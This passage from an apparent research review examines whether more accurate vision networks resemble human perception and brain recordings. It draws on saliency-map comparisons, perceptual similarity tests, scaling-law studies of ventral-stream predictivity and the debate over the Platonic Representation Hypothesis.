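The score depends heavily on how researchers make the network's map. In the Clicktionary study, Linsley and colleagues compared the human maps with three maps of the same network, VGG16, each made by a different method. Tracing the decision back through the layers gave a correlation of 0.33, measuring the network's sensitivity to changes in the picture gave 0.03, and a method designed to locate objects gave 0.10 or less. This range is wider than the 2022 gap between DenseNet121 and ConvNeXt, about 0.1 in raw correlation.

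Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show why a gradient can mislead. A network computes a score f for each label and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

Adding the same quantity g to every score doesn't change any of the probabilities, because the factor exp(g) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. This is true however g depends on the image. But the gradient of each score now includes the gradient of g, so two networks can give identical answers with identical confidence and still have completely different maps.

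This proof shows what is possible for gradients of the raw scores, which many studies use. In practice, the gradients of trained networks have a lot of structure. Srinivas and Fleuret argue that this structure reflects how well a network has implicitly learned what images of each class look like, which is different from learning which features separate the classes.

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this question on pictures with a handwritten digit in one half and a meaningless pattern in the other. The digit could be in either half, and only the digit determined the label. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both halves, because in other pictures the digit had been in the other half. After adversarial training, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

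The adversarially trained ResNet50 may therefore have produced the 2025 peak because its gradients show more faithfully which features it uses, not because those features are more humanlike. However, the 2022 sample included networks trained to be robust, and none of them beat DenseNet121. Shah and colleagues also worked with small image collections, so their result may not carry over fully to ImageNet.

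Network design causes some of the problem. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) found that gradient maps contain fine checkerboard patterns that have little to do with the network's decision. These patterns arise where a network shrinks its activity maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small block, and they appear even in an untrained ResNet50. Removing the fine detail made the gradient maps more faithful, but the best amount of filtering differed between designs. Since accurate networks tend to have newer designs, a trend in their agreement with people could partly come from differences in these patterns.

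Several of the researchers behind the original claim took part in this work, and they have some answers. Fel and colleagues chose gradients because they needed one method that would work on all 84 networks without separate tuning. When they shrank the maps by a factor of 4 or 16, which removes fine patterns, the trade-off remained. The animal experiment, which did not use gradients, supported the same conclusion. These are good replies to the worry about noise, but they do less to answer Shah and colleagues, because a gradient map that highlights the wrong half of a picture will still do so after it is shrunk.

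In the appendix of their 2022 study, Fel and colleagues also mapped a vision transformer's attention, to show how strongly each patch of the image contributes as information passes through the layers. The standard transformer's attention maps correlated with the human maps at 0.393, while its gradient maps scored only 28.7 percent. Even if the 0.393 has already been divided by human agreement, as the gradient scores were, the transformer's attention maps match the human maps slightly better than DenseNet121's gradient maps do. Training on human maps raised the transformer's gradient score to 72.6 percent but barely changed its attention correlation, which was 0.38. Fel and colleagues conclude that this training changes how the transformer turns visual information into a decision, rather than where it directs attention.

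In *Sparks of Explainability*, the doctoral thesis that followed, Fel (2024) is more sceptical about such maps in general. They helped people detect simple biases in a network but were of little use in complex cases. Fel suggests this is partly because the maps show which parts of an image a network relies on, but not which features it uses there. If a person recognised a dog by the shape of its face and a network by the texture of the fur there, their maps would agree.

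### Judging distorted patches

Perceptual similarity tests can compare models with people without using maps or brain recordings. Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022) used one in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* A person sees a 64-pixel-wide patch of a photograph and two distorted versions of it, such as one that is blurred and one with the wrong colours, then picks the version that looks closer to the original.

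To find a network's choice, the researchers run all three patches through it and measure how much its activity at several layers differs between the original and each distorted version. The version with the smaller total difference counts as the network's choice. The network's score for that comparison is the share of people who made the same choice. If four out of five people chose the blurred patch, the network gets 0.8 for choosing it and 0.2 for choosing the other. Its perceptual score is the average of these scores, multiplied by 100.

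Kumar and colleagues trained 722 networks on ImageNet pictures of the same small size, varying their depth, width, training time and other settings. Perceptual scores rose with accuracy up to a peak and then fell. Among networks with standard settings and a series of shallower ResNets, the correlation between accuracy and perceptual score past the peak was -0.84.

The scores themselves differ little:

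| Observer | Perceptual score |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 50 |
| Network with random weights, no training | 64.3 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 67.2 |
| ResNet-200 | 67.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 68.5 |
| AlexNet | 68.9 |
| ResNet-6 | 69.1 |
| ResNet-50, stopped after a few rounds of training | 69.7 |
| Human ceiling | 73.9 |

All 722 networks scored between 65.0 and 69.7. An untrained network scores 64.3, so most of the score above chance comes from the network's basic structure. ResNet-200 scores 1.5 points lower than ResNet-6, which is about 16 percent of the distance between the untrained network and the human ceiling. A correlation of -0.84 means that the decline is regular, but not necessarily large.

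The inverted U relationship between accuracy and perceptual score is probably not an accident of sampling. The main comparison averaged five training runs for each network, and the inverted U appeared when the team varied depth, width, training time or weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The results for training time are the most persuasive because they follow each network as it trains, so differences between designs can't explain them. ResNet-50 and ResNet-200 reached their best perceptual scores within the first few passes through the training images, at an accuracy of only 15 to 25 percent. Later, each sudden rise in accuracy came with a sudden drop in perceptual score.

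Kumar and colleagues tried several explanations, and none was sufficient:

- Comparing overall image statistics instead of matching positions improved the scores, but the inverted U remained.
- The decline was also present at the single best layer, so it doesn't come from averaging good layers with bad ones.
- Networks with low scores were not less sensitive to the distortions, and they did not rely more on fine detail to classify pictures.
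- Training on fewer ImageNet categories narrowed the gap between ResNet-6 and ResNet-200 but did not close it.
- Fitting a simple weighting of the network's activity to human choices reduced the gap from 1.5 to 0.8 points.

The last two results suggest that the gap comes partly from the need to separate many similar categories and partly from how much weight a network gives to information it still has.

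### Vision transformers and image quality

Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* They drew on a public collection of more than 50,000 vision transformers whose makers had systematically varied the training. They used TID2013, a set of 25 photographs, each distorted in 24 ways at five strengths, with human ratings of the quality of every distorted picture. For each transformer, they measured the distance between its final representations of the original and the distorted picture, and correlated these distances with the ratings.

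Larger transformers agreed less with people. For a fixed total number of training images, using 13 million different pictures instead of 1.3 million made little difference. Repeating the same pictures more often in training reduced agreement, especially in the largest transformers. So did stronger data augmentation (automatically altering the training pictures) and stronger regularisation (here, randomly switching off parts of the network during training). Agreement fell as ImageNet accuracy rose. The short paper plots these trends but does not report the size of the correlation.

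Augmentation trains a network to give the same label to a picture and to an altered copy, so the network learns to treat some alterations as unimportant. People asked about image quality do the opposite, because they are rating the alteration itself. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues compare the final representations, where the pressure to ignore alterations should be strongest, so the transformers may score poorly partly because they have learned their task well. This explanation is less convincing for Kumar and colleagues' results, because they used several layers and found no link between perceptual score and sensitivity to distortion.

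### Distortions and concepts

Neither test of distorted pictures measures whether a network groups objects as people do. Kumar and colleagues state that their distortions are all low-level, such as blur and changes of colour. The patches are small so that people attend to local changes rather than to what the picture shows. A network could judge blur differently from people and still represent a strawberry as closer to a banana than to a fire engine.

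Low-level tests are useful because, as *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (2025) points out, comparisons of accuracy and errors may not reveal whether networks share the bottlenecks of human vision or ignore the same changes in an image. The paper also cites earlier work in which vision transformers were more accurate than convolutional networks and made errors more like people's. A model can therefore become more humanlike in one kind of behaviour while becoming less so in another.

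The declines also begin at very different points. Perceptual scores peaked in networks with 20 to 40 percent accuracy on small ImageNet pictures, and ResNet-18, at 52 percent, was already past the peak. Agreement with people on image features was still rising at accuracies where perceptual scores were well past their peak, even allowing for small pictures being harder to classify. If a single change in how networks process images caused both declines, they should begin at about the same stage.

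## The case that likeness levels off but does not fall

Most of the declines described so far come from networks that different teams trained for their own purposes. A new and accurate network in such a collection usually differs from an older one in size, design, training images and training method all at once. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) gives this as part of the reason it remains unclear what makes a network resemble the human brain. To separate these influences, Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks for *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2025). As they added data and computing power, neural predictivity rose and then levelled off, while behavioural alignment kept improving.

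### Six hundred networks trained from scratch

Gokce and Schrimpf varied three things:

- **Design.** They used six families: AlexNet, ResNet, EfficientNet, ConvNeXt, vision transformers and CORnet-S, a convolutional network with recurrent connections inspired by the brain.
- **Size.** Besides the standard sizes, they trained 33 modified versions of ResNet18. In 22 of them they changed the width, from a sixteenth of the original to four times as wide, and in 11 the depth.
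- **Training images.** Networks learned from ImageNet or from EcoSet, a collection of over 1.5 million pictures in 565 categories chosen to reflect the objects that matter to people. Some networks saw the whole collection, others only 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 or 300 pictures per category.

They scored the networks on Brain-Score's recordings from four areas of the ventral stream. The recordings from V1 and V2 cover about 100 neurons in each area and 315 pictures of textures. The others cover 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT, with 2,560 pictures.

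To measure behavioural alignment, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each network's activity for 2,160 labelled pictures, then tested it on 240 others. The score is the correlation between the classifier's pattern of confusions (which objects it mistakes for which) and that of primates. They divided all scores by the noise ceiling.

The early rise may be less steep than it looks. For each brain area, the team picked the best layer in the fully trained version of a network and used the same layer in versions trained on fewer pictures, where another layer might have worked better. The team also picked the layers using the same recordings on which it scored the networks, but a check against recordings that Brain-Score keeps private gave almost identical results.

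### Two fitted curves

Gokce and Schrimpf summarised the results with two curves. S is the score, and C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, in units of 10^13:

neural score: S = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

behavioural score: S = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

In each formula the first number is the limit, and the rest is the distance still to go, which shrinks as C grows. Take a network trained with 10^19 operations, so that C is 10^6. Then C^(−0.16) is 0.11, and 0.55 times 0.11 is 0.06, which leaves a neural score of 0.42. Other values follow in the same way:

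| Training operations | C | Neural score | Behavioural score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 10^3 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 10^19 | 10^6 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10^22 | 10^9 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| 10^25 | 10^12 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

Between the second and third rows, a thousand times more computing adds 0.04 to the neural score and 0.21 to the behavioural score. The behavioural score gains more because it starts near zero and its fitted limit is much higher. But it approaches that limit more slowly, since the same increase removes only a third of its remaining gap, compared with about two thirds for the neural score.

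The lower rows are outside the range the experiment tested. A later paper from the same group reports that the largest of these networks needs 1.7 × 10^17 operations for one forward pass over its training pictures. If we assume a hundred passes, and that learning triples the computation in each, training took about 5 × 10^19 operations. The third row is then about 200 times the most computation the team used to train any network.

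Gokce and Schrimpf predict that behavioural alignment will approach a perfect score at large scale, which takes the extrapolation much further. For alignment to reach 0.9, C^(−0.06) would have to fall to 0.1 / 1.4, or 0.071. That requires a C of about 10^19, or about 10^32 operations, which is more than a trillion times the largest training run in the study. This figure is imprecise because the published exponent has only two decimals. An exponent of 0.065 would give about 4 × 10^30 operations, and 0.055 would give about 7 × 10^33. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that their curves may not hold beyond the scales they tested.

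The equation also limits what the curves can show. Under the restrictions placed on its constants in the fitting, the score can only rise towards a limit no higher than 1. The behavioural limit was 1, the highest value allowed, so the fit found no sign of a lower ceiling. This is weaker than evidence that the networks are heading for a perfect score.

More importantly, a curve of this kind cannot turn downwards. If likeness dipped slightly among the most accurate networks, the curve would run through the middle of their scores. The evidence against a fall therefore has to come from the scores of individual networks.

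Gokce and Schrimpf also tested a second sample of 94 ready-made networks from two public libraries. These included CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, and DINOv2, a self-supervised vision transformer trained on a large and varied set of images. Extensive training improved these networks' behavioural scores, but their neural scores stayed near the same plateau. Linsley and colleagues had seen a decline in a similarly mixed collection in 2023. Gokce and Schrimpf cite that study as consistent with saturation, although Linsley and colleagues claimed that the best scores fall.

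They place a comparison of networks and brains by Conwell, Prince and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, 2024) in the same line of earlier work. That comparison also relied on ready-made networks.

### What data, size and design contribute

Adding training pictures raised likeness more than enlarging the networks did. Likeness here is the average of five scores, four neural and one behavioural. When the team enlarged the networks but kept the full training set fixed, the average levelled off at an estimated 0.44. When they added pictures, the predicted limit was 0.46 for ImageNet and 0.48 for EcoSet.

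They also estimated how best to divide a larger computing budget, C, between pictures and parameters. The number of pictures should grow as C^0.7 and the number of parameters as C^0.3. With ten times the computing power, that is about five times as many pictures and twice as many parameters.

The kind of picture a network trains on also matters. ResNet18 networks trained on a version of ImageNet with 11 million pictures and 10,450 categories scored close to the curve fitted to the smaller collections. Networks trained on Places365, which contains scenes such as landscapes and rooms, scored below it. Training on 1.2 million handwritten digits barely improved the scores. To predict the brain well, a network therefore needs training pictures that contain a wide range of objects, not just more training.

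A model's design made much less difference once it had been trained on many images. ResNets and EfficientNets predicted neurons fairly well before any training, because filtering an image locally and repeatedly already produces some brain-like responses. Vision transformers and ConvNeXts started lower and needed many more images, but all the families reached similar levels with the full training sets. CORnet-S led when images were scarce, but the others caught up.

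*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict*, an earlier comparison with human visual areas, had also found that every design predicted the brain data about equally well after training and fitting. It suggested that the networks' shared structure, deep layers of filters that each cover a limited part of the image, mattered more than their differences. The vision transformers make this explanation less likely, since attention connects distant parts of an image from the first layer. Limited filters seem to give a network an early advantage that networks without them can match with enough training.

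The training method did not change the plateau in neural alignment either. Gokce and Schrimpf trained ResNets with SimCLR, a self-supervised method that teaches a network to respond similarly to two altered copies of the same picture and differently to other pictures. As in networks trained with labels, behavioural alignment kept rising with computing power while neural alignment levelled off. A small vision transformer reached a given neural score in fewer steps with self-supervised training than with labels, but ended at about the same level. Ten extra rounds of adversarial training improved the alignment of ResNets, and the gains followed the existing curves relating alignment to computing power.

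Scaling up the models increased their likeness to behaviour most, followed by IT, V4, V2 and V1, so later areas of the ventral stream gained more than earlier ones. If larger networks were losing what they share with IT, one would expect IT to depart from this order, but it did not over the range of these experiments.

### Eight sets of recordings

All the neural scores in the 2025 study came from a few macaques. In 2026, Gokce and colleagues used eight sets of recordings, five of them from people. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. EEG records voltages on the scalp, and MEG records the weak magnetic fields outside the head. The scores in the last column come from the usual regression, or linear readout, fitted on all the available pictures.

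| Recordings | Subjects | Pictures for fitting | Average noise ceiling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes, V1 and V2 | several macaques, pooled | 121 | 0.88 | – |
| Electrodes, V4 and IT | 2 macaques | 2,880 | 0.87 | – |
| Electrodes, V1, V4 and IT | 2 macaques | 22,248 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| fMRI, Natural Scenes Dataset | 8 people | about 9,000 each | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| fMRI, THINGS | 3 people | 8,640 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
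| MEG, THINGS | 4 people | 22,248 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| EEG, THINGS, first set | 10 people | 22,248 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| EEG, THINGS, second set | 10 people | 16,540 | 0.49 | 0.45 |

THINGS is the collection of object photographs behind the odd-one-out choices. Several laboratories have used it with different recording methods.

In all eight sets, predictivity rose with computing power, number of training pictures and network size, then levelled off. The 12 larger networks that followed the same curves are better evidence for a plateau than the curves themselves, because the curves were fitted without them. Some were trained on about 1,600 times as many pictures as any network used in the fit. The 12 include DINOv2, DINOv3 and CLIP, which reached similar predictivity despite large differences in size and training data.

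The team also tested three other kinds of network: an adversarially trained ResNet-152; V-JEPA2, which learns from video; and Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images. Their overall scores were close, but the adversarially trained network did best on the electrode and EEG recordings, and Qwen3-VL did best on fMRI and MEG. Networks with similar averages can therefore differ in which parts of the visual system they resemble.

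Regression can miss a growing mismatch, so Gokce and colleagues repeated the analysis with ordinary representational similarity analysis. The scores again moved in the same direction with scale, although the trend was weaker. They should have fallen if larger networks had contained increasing amounts of activity unrelated to the brain. However, the team used the same layers that regression had selected, so the test would not detect a mismatch elsewhere in the network.

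In all 84 brain areas and groups of sensors, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy predicted the responses better, whether they had trained on ImageNet or on EcoSet. For ImageNet networks, the correlation between accuracy and how well they predicted responses was 0.83 in IT in the older macaque recordings and 0.82 in the newer ones. It was weaker in earlier areas, for example 0.62 in V1.

To keep poorly trained networks from driving the result, Gokce and colleagues repeated the calculation for networks above 40 percent accuracy, using the average over all eight sets. The correlation was still 0.67 for networks trained on ImageNet and 0.72 for those trained on EcoSet. But Linsley and colleagues place the turning point near 70 percent ImageNet accuracy, and a rise between 40 and 70 percent could produce correlations of this size even if scores were flat or falling gently above 70. The result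 shows that the gains continue well past the poorest networks, but it leaves the disputed range above 70 percent largely untested.

### Which objects belong together

Muttenthaler and colleagues found a flat relationship using behavior rather than brain recordings. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and agreement with people in the odd-one-out test was 0.099.

To test whether accurate networks are poor at judging which objects are related, the team built a second odd-one-out task in which the right answer followed from the 20 broad groups of CIFAR-100, another collection of labelled pictures. ImageNet accuracy correlated strongly with performance on this task. More accurate networks are better at grouping objects into given categories, but this improvement doesn't carry over to the similarities that people perceive.

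Like Gokce and Schrimpf, they compared networks that differed in one respect at a time. Networks of different designs trained with the same objective (the quantity that training tries to improve) agreed with people about equally often, although their ImageNet accuracies differed widely. Agreement varied substantially among networks of one design, ResNet-50, trained with different objectives. The number of parameters made no visible difference to agreement.

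The training objective also mattered among self-supervised networks. SimCLR and MoCo-v2 train a network to match altered copies of the same picture and to separate different pictures. Their networks were more humanlike than those trained with Barlow Twins, SwAV and VICReg, which only match copies, even though those three were more accurate on ImageNet. The training objective explains this difference better than accuracy does.

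The second important factor was training data. Networks trained on images with text, and a very large vision transformer trained on Google's private JFT-3B collection, generally matched people's judgments better than networks trained on ImageNet alone. For sports-related objects, ImageNet networks made many errors even on triplets where people should agree almost completely, while the networks with broader training made almost none. But networks trained on EcoSet, a dataset intended to bring networks closer to human perception, matched people's judgments less well than ImageNet networks of the same design. In Gokce and Schrimpf's study, EcoSet had the slightly higher limit, so which training set is better depends on the kind of likeness being measured.

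#### The effect of a learned transformation

Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted their reweighting of network activity, a linear transformation, to human choices as follows.

1. Each picture's activity pattern x is multiplied by a table of adjustable weights W. This can strengthen, weaken or mix the network's units.
2. The similarity s of two pictures is the sum of the products of their transformed patterns, unit by unit.
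3. The three similarities in a triplet determine how likely people are to see a given pair as closest. For pictures i, j and k:

p(i and j closest) = exp(s_ij) / [exp(s_ij) + exp(s_ik) + exp(s_jk)]

4. A program adjusts W until the pairs that people actually chose have the highest possible probability, with a penalty for large weights.
5. The team tests the result on triplets made up of objects that played no part in the fitting.

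For example, if the three similarities are 2, 1 and 0, the first pair has a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1), or 0.67.

The transformation improved agreement with people's odd-one-out choices and with two other sets of human judgments, in which 20 people each had arranged pictures on a screen so that similar ones lay close together. The fit used none of these other judgments, so W captured something more general than people's habits on the odd-one-out test.

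Among the networks trained on images with text, the more accurate ones agreed with people less before the transformation, but afterwards the relationship became slightly positive. The more accurate of these networks seem to have kept the relevant distinctions but given them less weight. Across all networks, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and agreement rose only to 0.222.

The best networks reached between 60 and 61.5 percent after the transformation, about four fifths of the way from guessing to the maximum. The networks trained on images with text had similar scores, even though their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. Muttenthaler and colleagues concluded that larger datasets alone were unlikely to close the gap.

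Their plateau therefore differs from Gokce and Schrimpf's, in which neural predictivity rises with ImageNet accuracy and then levels off. Agreement on similarity hardly depends on ImageNet accuracy, but it improves with more varied training until further variety also seems to stop helping.

### What could be setting the limit

A plateau means that something other than the size of the training run now limits likeness. It could be the networks themselves, the mapping from network to brain, or the brain recordings.

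Dividing by the noise ceiling corrects for noise in the recorded responses to the test pictures, but not for noise in the responses from which the regression learns its weights. In four of the eight sets, each picture used for fitting appeared only once, compared with 12 to 30 times for each test picture. Poorly estimated weights would lower the score of every network, including a perfect model of the brain.

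Gokce and colleagues tested this by varying the number of pictures used to fit the readout. Scores rose steadily with more pictures, and this improved them more than any other change in the study. The fitted curves approach a perfect score of 1 for THINGS fMRI, MEG and both EEG sets. The limit is above 0.9 for the newer macaque recordings and about 0.8 for the Natural Scenes Dataset.

These limits call for the same caution as the limit for behaviour. On the first EEG set, the exponent is about 0.05, so halving the remaining gap would take about a million times as many pictures. Still, the curves do show that a plateau in pretraining, measured with today's recordings, can lie well below what the same networks could reach.

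The score also depends on the readout used to predict brain responses from the network. Gokce and colleagues built one that uses attention to combine information from different parts of the picture and shares most of its weights between subjects. It has about a tenth of the parameters of the linear readout, but it raised the score on the newer macaque recordings from 0.80 to 0.85 and on the Natural Scenes Dataset from 0.69 to 0.72. On MEG it scored lower than the linear readout, 0.41 against 0.45. Where it helped, the networks already contained information about the brain's responses that the linear readout had missed.

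Neither explanation rules out that the networks themselves have stopped improving. The newer macaque recordings have the least noise and are among the sets with the most pictures for fitting, so a continued gain should be easiest to see there. But scores levelled off with more pretraining in those recordings too. Gokce and colleagues attribute much of the plateau to the training signal, because further training on brain recordings raised the scores slightly when additional ordinary training no longer did.

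The odd-one-out results also suggest that the networks themselves limit the match, because noise in brain recordings can't explain why the best ones stop at 61.5 percent when the maximum is 67.2. A statistical model called VICE, which describes each object by 45 properties inferred from people's choices, reaches about 64 percent. But VICE can't process new images, and it had the advantage of being fitted to choices about the same pictures it was tested on. Part of the remaining gap may therefore reflect how hard it is to predict choices about new objects. A nonlinear transformation, which Muttenthaler and colleagues did not try, might also raise the networks' score.

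## The case that capable models converge with each other and with the brain

Gokce and Schrimpf's curves show how likeness to the brain changes with scale, but not why a network should resemble a brain at all. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed a general reason in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that neural networks are converging on one shared statistical model of reality, even when they differ in design, training task and kind of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things outside. Photographs and sentences are like the shadows, and a network trained on enough of them should learn something about the world that produced them.

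If brains have learned the same model of the world, capable networks should come to resemble brains as well as each other. Resemblance to brains is a separate claim, though, and most of the evidence is about resemblance among networks.

### Why capable networks might converge

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. One is that every task a network has to perform rules out some representations. Many ways of encoding a picture let a network separate cats from cars, but far fewer also let it judge distances and recognise materials. Two networks that must do all of this are therefore more likely to end up with similar representations. More training data also rules out some representations.

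Larger networks should also converge more. If there is a best representation, two large networks can both get close to it, whereas two small ones may be unable to compute it and end up with different approximations.

A large network could still produce the right answers in its own needlessly complicated way. Huh and colleagues expect training to prevent this because deep networks tend to find simple solutions, a tendency they argue is stronger in larger networks.

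The hypothesis depends heavily on this preference for simple solutions, because networks can perform equally well with different representations. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) analyses simplified networks that compute only weighted sums. Two such networks can converge perfectly, but most of the solutions with the lowest possible error do not match one another, so convergence depends on which solution training reaches.

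Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, demonstrated this with linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress and reconstruct their input. Under plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of training runs agreed on the distances between inputs, however much data they were trained on. With weight decay, pairs agreed reliably once each run had about 4,000 examples. Larger image networks were less sensitive to weight decay, and with 250,000 training pictures, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on which pictures were neighbours even without it.

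The three arguments apply to networks that do many things well. Huh and colleagues note that a narrow task may reward shortcuts that have little to do with reality, and they give ImageNet classification as an example of a single task that constrains a network less than many tasks would. A decline in brain-likeness among networks tuned for ImageNet would therefore not refute the hypothesis, though a decline among broadly trained networks would be much harder to reconcile with it.

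### What the shared representation might be

To make "a statistical model of reality" precise, Huh and colleagues describe an idealised world made up of separate events, some of which tend to occur close together in time. A contrastive network learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred together from pairs drawn at random. In the best such network, the similarity of two observations a and b is

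similarity(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together, and P(a) and P(b) are their individual probabilities. Suppose a and b each have a probability of 10 percent and occur together with a probability of 2 percent. That is twice the 1 percent expected if they were independent, so their similarity is log 2, or 0.69, plus the constant.

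Suppose that every event has exactly one picture and one caption. Any two pictures then occur together as often as their captions do, so a network trained on the pictures and another trained on the captions learn the same similarities. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not strictly cover such captions. The proof also concerns contrastive networks, not networks trained to sort pictures into categories.

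They tested the idea on colours. They counted how often pairs of colours appear within four pixels of each other in a collection of small photographs, then arranged the colours so that those often found together lay close together. They made a second arrangement from language models' representations of 20 colour words. Both roughly matched a standard chart in which the distance between colours corresponds to how different they look to people. In this case, two kinds of training data produced arrangements close to human perception, though the layout of colours is far simpler than the layout of objects.

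### Counting shared neighbours

To measure convergence, Huh and colleagues count how often two networks place the same items close together.

1. Both networks process the same set of pictures. To compare a vision network with a language model, a program trained on text alone, the experimenters give the language model the pictures' captions.
2. For each picture, they list the k pictures whose activity patterns are most similar to its own, once for each network.
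3. They divide the number of pictures that appear on both lists by k.
4. The average over all pictures is the mutual nearest-neighbour score.

Suppose there are six pictures and k = 2. Network A groups the pictures by the kind of object, while network B is also influenced by the background. In these pictures, a cat and a car are both on a driveway, and a wolf and a lorry are both in snow.

| Picture | Nearest in network A | Nearest in network B | Shared |
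|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, car | 1 of 2 |
| Dog | cat, wolf | cat, wolf | 2 of 2 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | dog, lorry | 1 of 2 |
| Car | lorry, bus | bus, cat | 1 of 2 |
| Lorry | bus, car | bus, wolf | 1 of 2 |
| Bus | lorry, car | lorry, car | 2 of 2 |

The networks share 8 of 12 neighbours, so the score is 0.67. Two unrelated networks would score k / (n − 1) on average, where k is the number of neighbours counted for each picture and n is the number of pictures. That is 2 / 5, or 0.40, in this example, so 0.67 is less impressive than it looks. With 1,024 pictures and k = 10, the chance score is about 0.01.

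The measure ignores how far away the k nearest neighbours are and ignores everything beyond them. Huh and colleagues chose it partly because a stricter measure had shown only a very weak trend. They argue that it may not matter whether two networks agree on how different two unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

### The original results

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision networks on 1,000 photographs of places, with k = 10. They measured competence on 19 varied visual tasks and counted a task as solved if a network reached at least 80 percent of the best score. Networks that solved more tasks agreed more with each other.

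The sample limits how far this result generalizes. It contained 17 vision transformers, from tiny to giant, and 61 ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s, including one with random weights and many trained on artificial images. The comparison shows that competent networks resemble each other more than poorly trained ones do, but part of that resemblance may come from shared designs and training data. The comparison also provides little evidence about differences among the very best networks, where Linsley and colleagues report the decline in likeness to the brain.

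The result for vision and language was more surprising, because the two kinds of network shared no training data. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, compared every layer of each vision network with every layer of each language model, and kept the highest score. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision networks. More capable vision networks also agreed more with the language models.

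CLIP, which was trained on images and text, matched the language models more closely than the purely visual networks did. The match weakened after CLIP was fine-tuned to label ImageNet images. This fits the view that tuning a network for a single labelling task can move it away from a shared representation, though it is one observation about one family of networks.

The scores reached only 0.16, meaning that a picture and its caption shared on average 1.6 of their 10 nearest neighbours. This is about 16 times chance but far from a complete match. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. More detailed captions raised the scores, so part of the gap comes from what the captions omit.

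Their discussion of brains rests on earlier studies, including one by Yamins and colleagues. The usual explanation for the resemblance is that evolution and training shaped brains and networks for similar tasks. They add that both face the same problem of extracting structure from images and sounds. They also cite research in which networks judged the similarity of pictures as people do. But Kumar and colleagues had already found that this agreement declines among accurate ImageNet networks.

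*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that Huh and colleagues discuss brains only briefly, and it spells out what their hypothesis would predict. If brains share the representation that models converge on, then larger models and models trained on more tasks or several kinds of data should match brain recordings better. Gokce and Schrimpf found that the match to brain recordings plateaus, which fits this prediction only in part.

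### How much of the convergence is chance?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that large networks can score as similar merely because they are large. It examined centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items in one network with those in the other and gives 1 for a perfect match. With a fixed set of pictures, the CKA score of two unrelated networks rises with the number of units they have. Depth raises scores further when researchers keep only the best-matching pair of layers. Two 12-layer networks offer 144 pairs and two 24-layer networks offer 576, so deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

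To correct for both effects, the team shuffled the items so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and then repeated the whole calculation, including the choice of the best layers. Many shuffles show what scores chance produces. The threshold t is the score that chance exceeds only 5 percent of the time, and the calibrated score is

calibrated score = (score − t) / (1 − t)

or zero if the score is below t.

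Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, tested on the same 1,024 Wikipedia pictures. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. As capability rose, the models became more alike in which items they placed close together, but not in how close they placed them. The team therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods rather than on one overall geometry.

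In October 2026, Shi and colleagues replied that the calibration itself can remove a global trend. They found that the layer with the highest chance score sets the threshold, even if another layer has the best match. If the raw score rises from 0.50 in a small model to 0.60 in a large one while the threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.40, the calibrated score falls from 0.38 to 0.33.

They tested this on four families of language models, measuring the trend as the rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA score with vision networks.

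| Family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The two LLaMA families had only three sizes each, so their correlations are very uncertain. More importantly, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families when Shi and colleagues used a fixed middle or final layer instead of the best match. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right because their results weaken the evidence against it but don't strongly support it.

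Experiments by Shi and colleagues also weaken confidence in the trend in the neighbour score. Huh and colleagues had limited extreme activity values before comparing networks. When Shi and colleagues left out this step for the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the trend reversed, from 0.84 to −0.92.

### Larger collections and better captions

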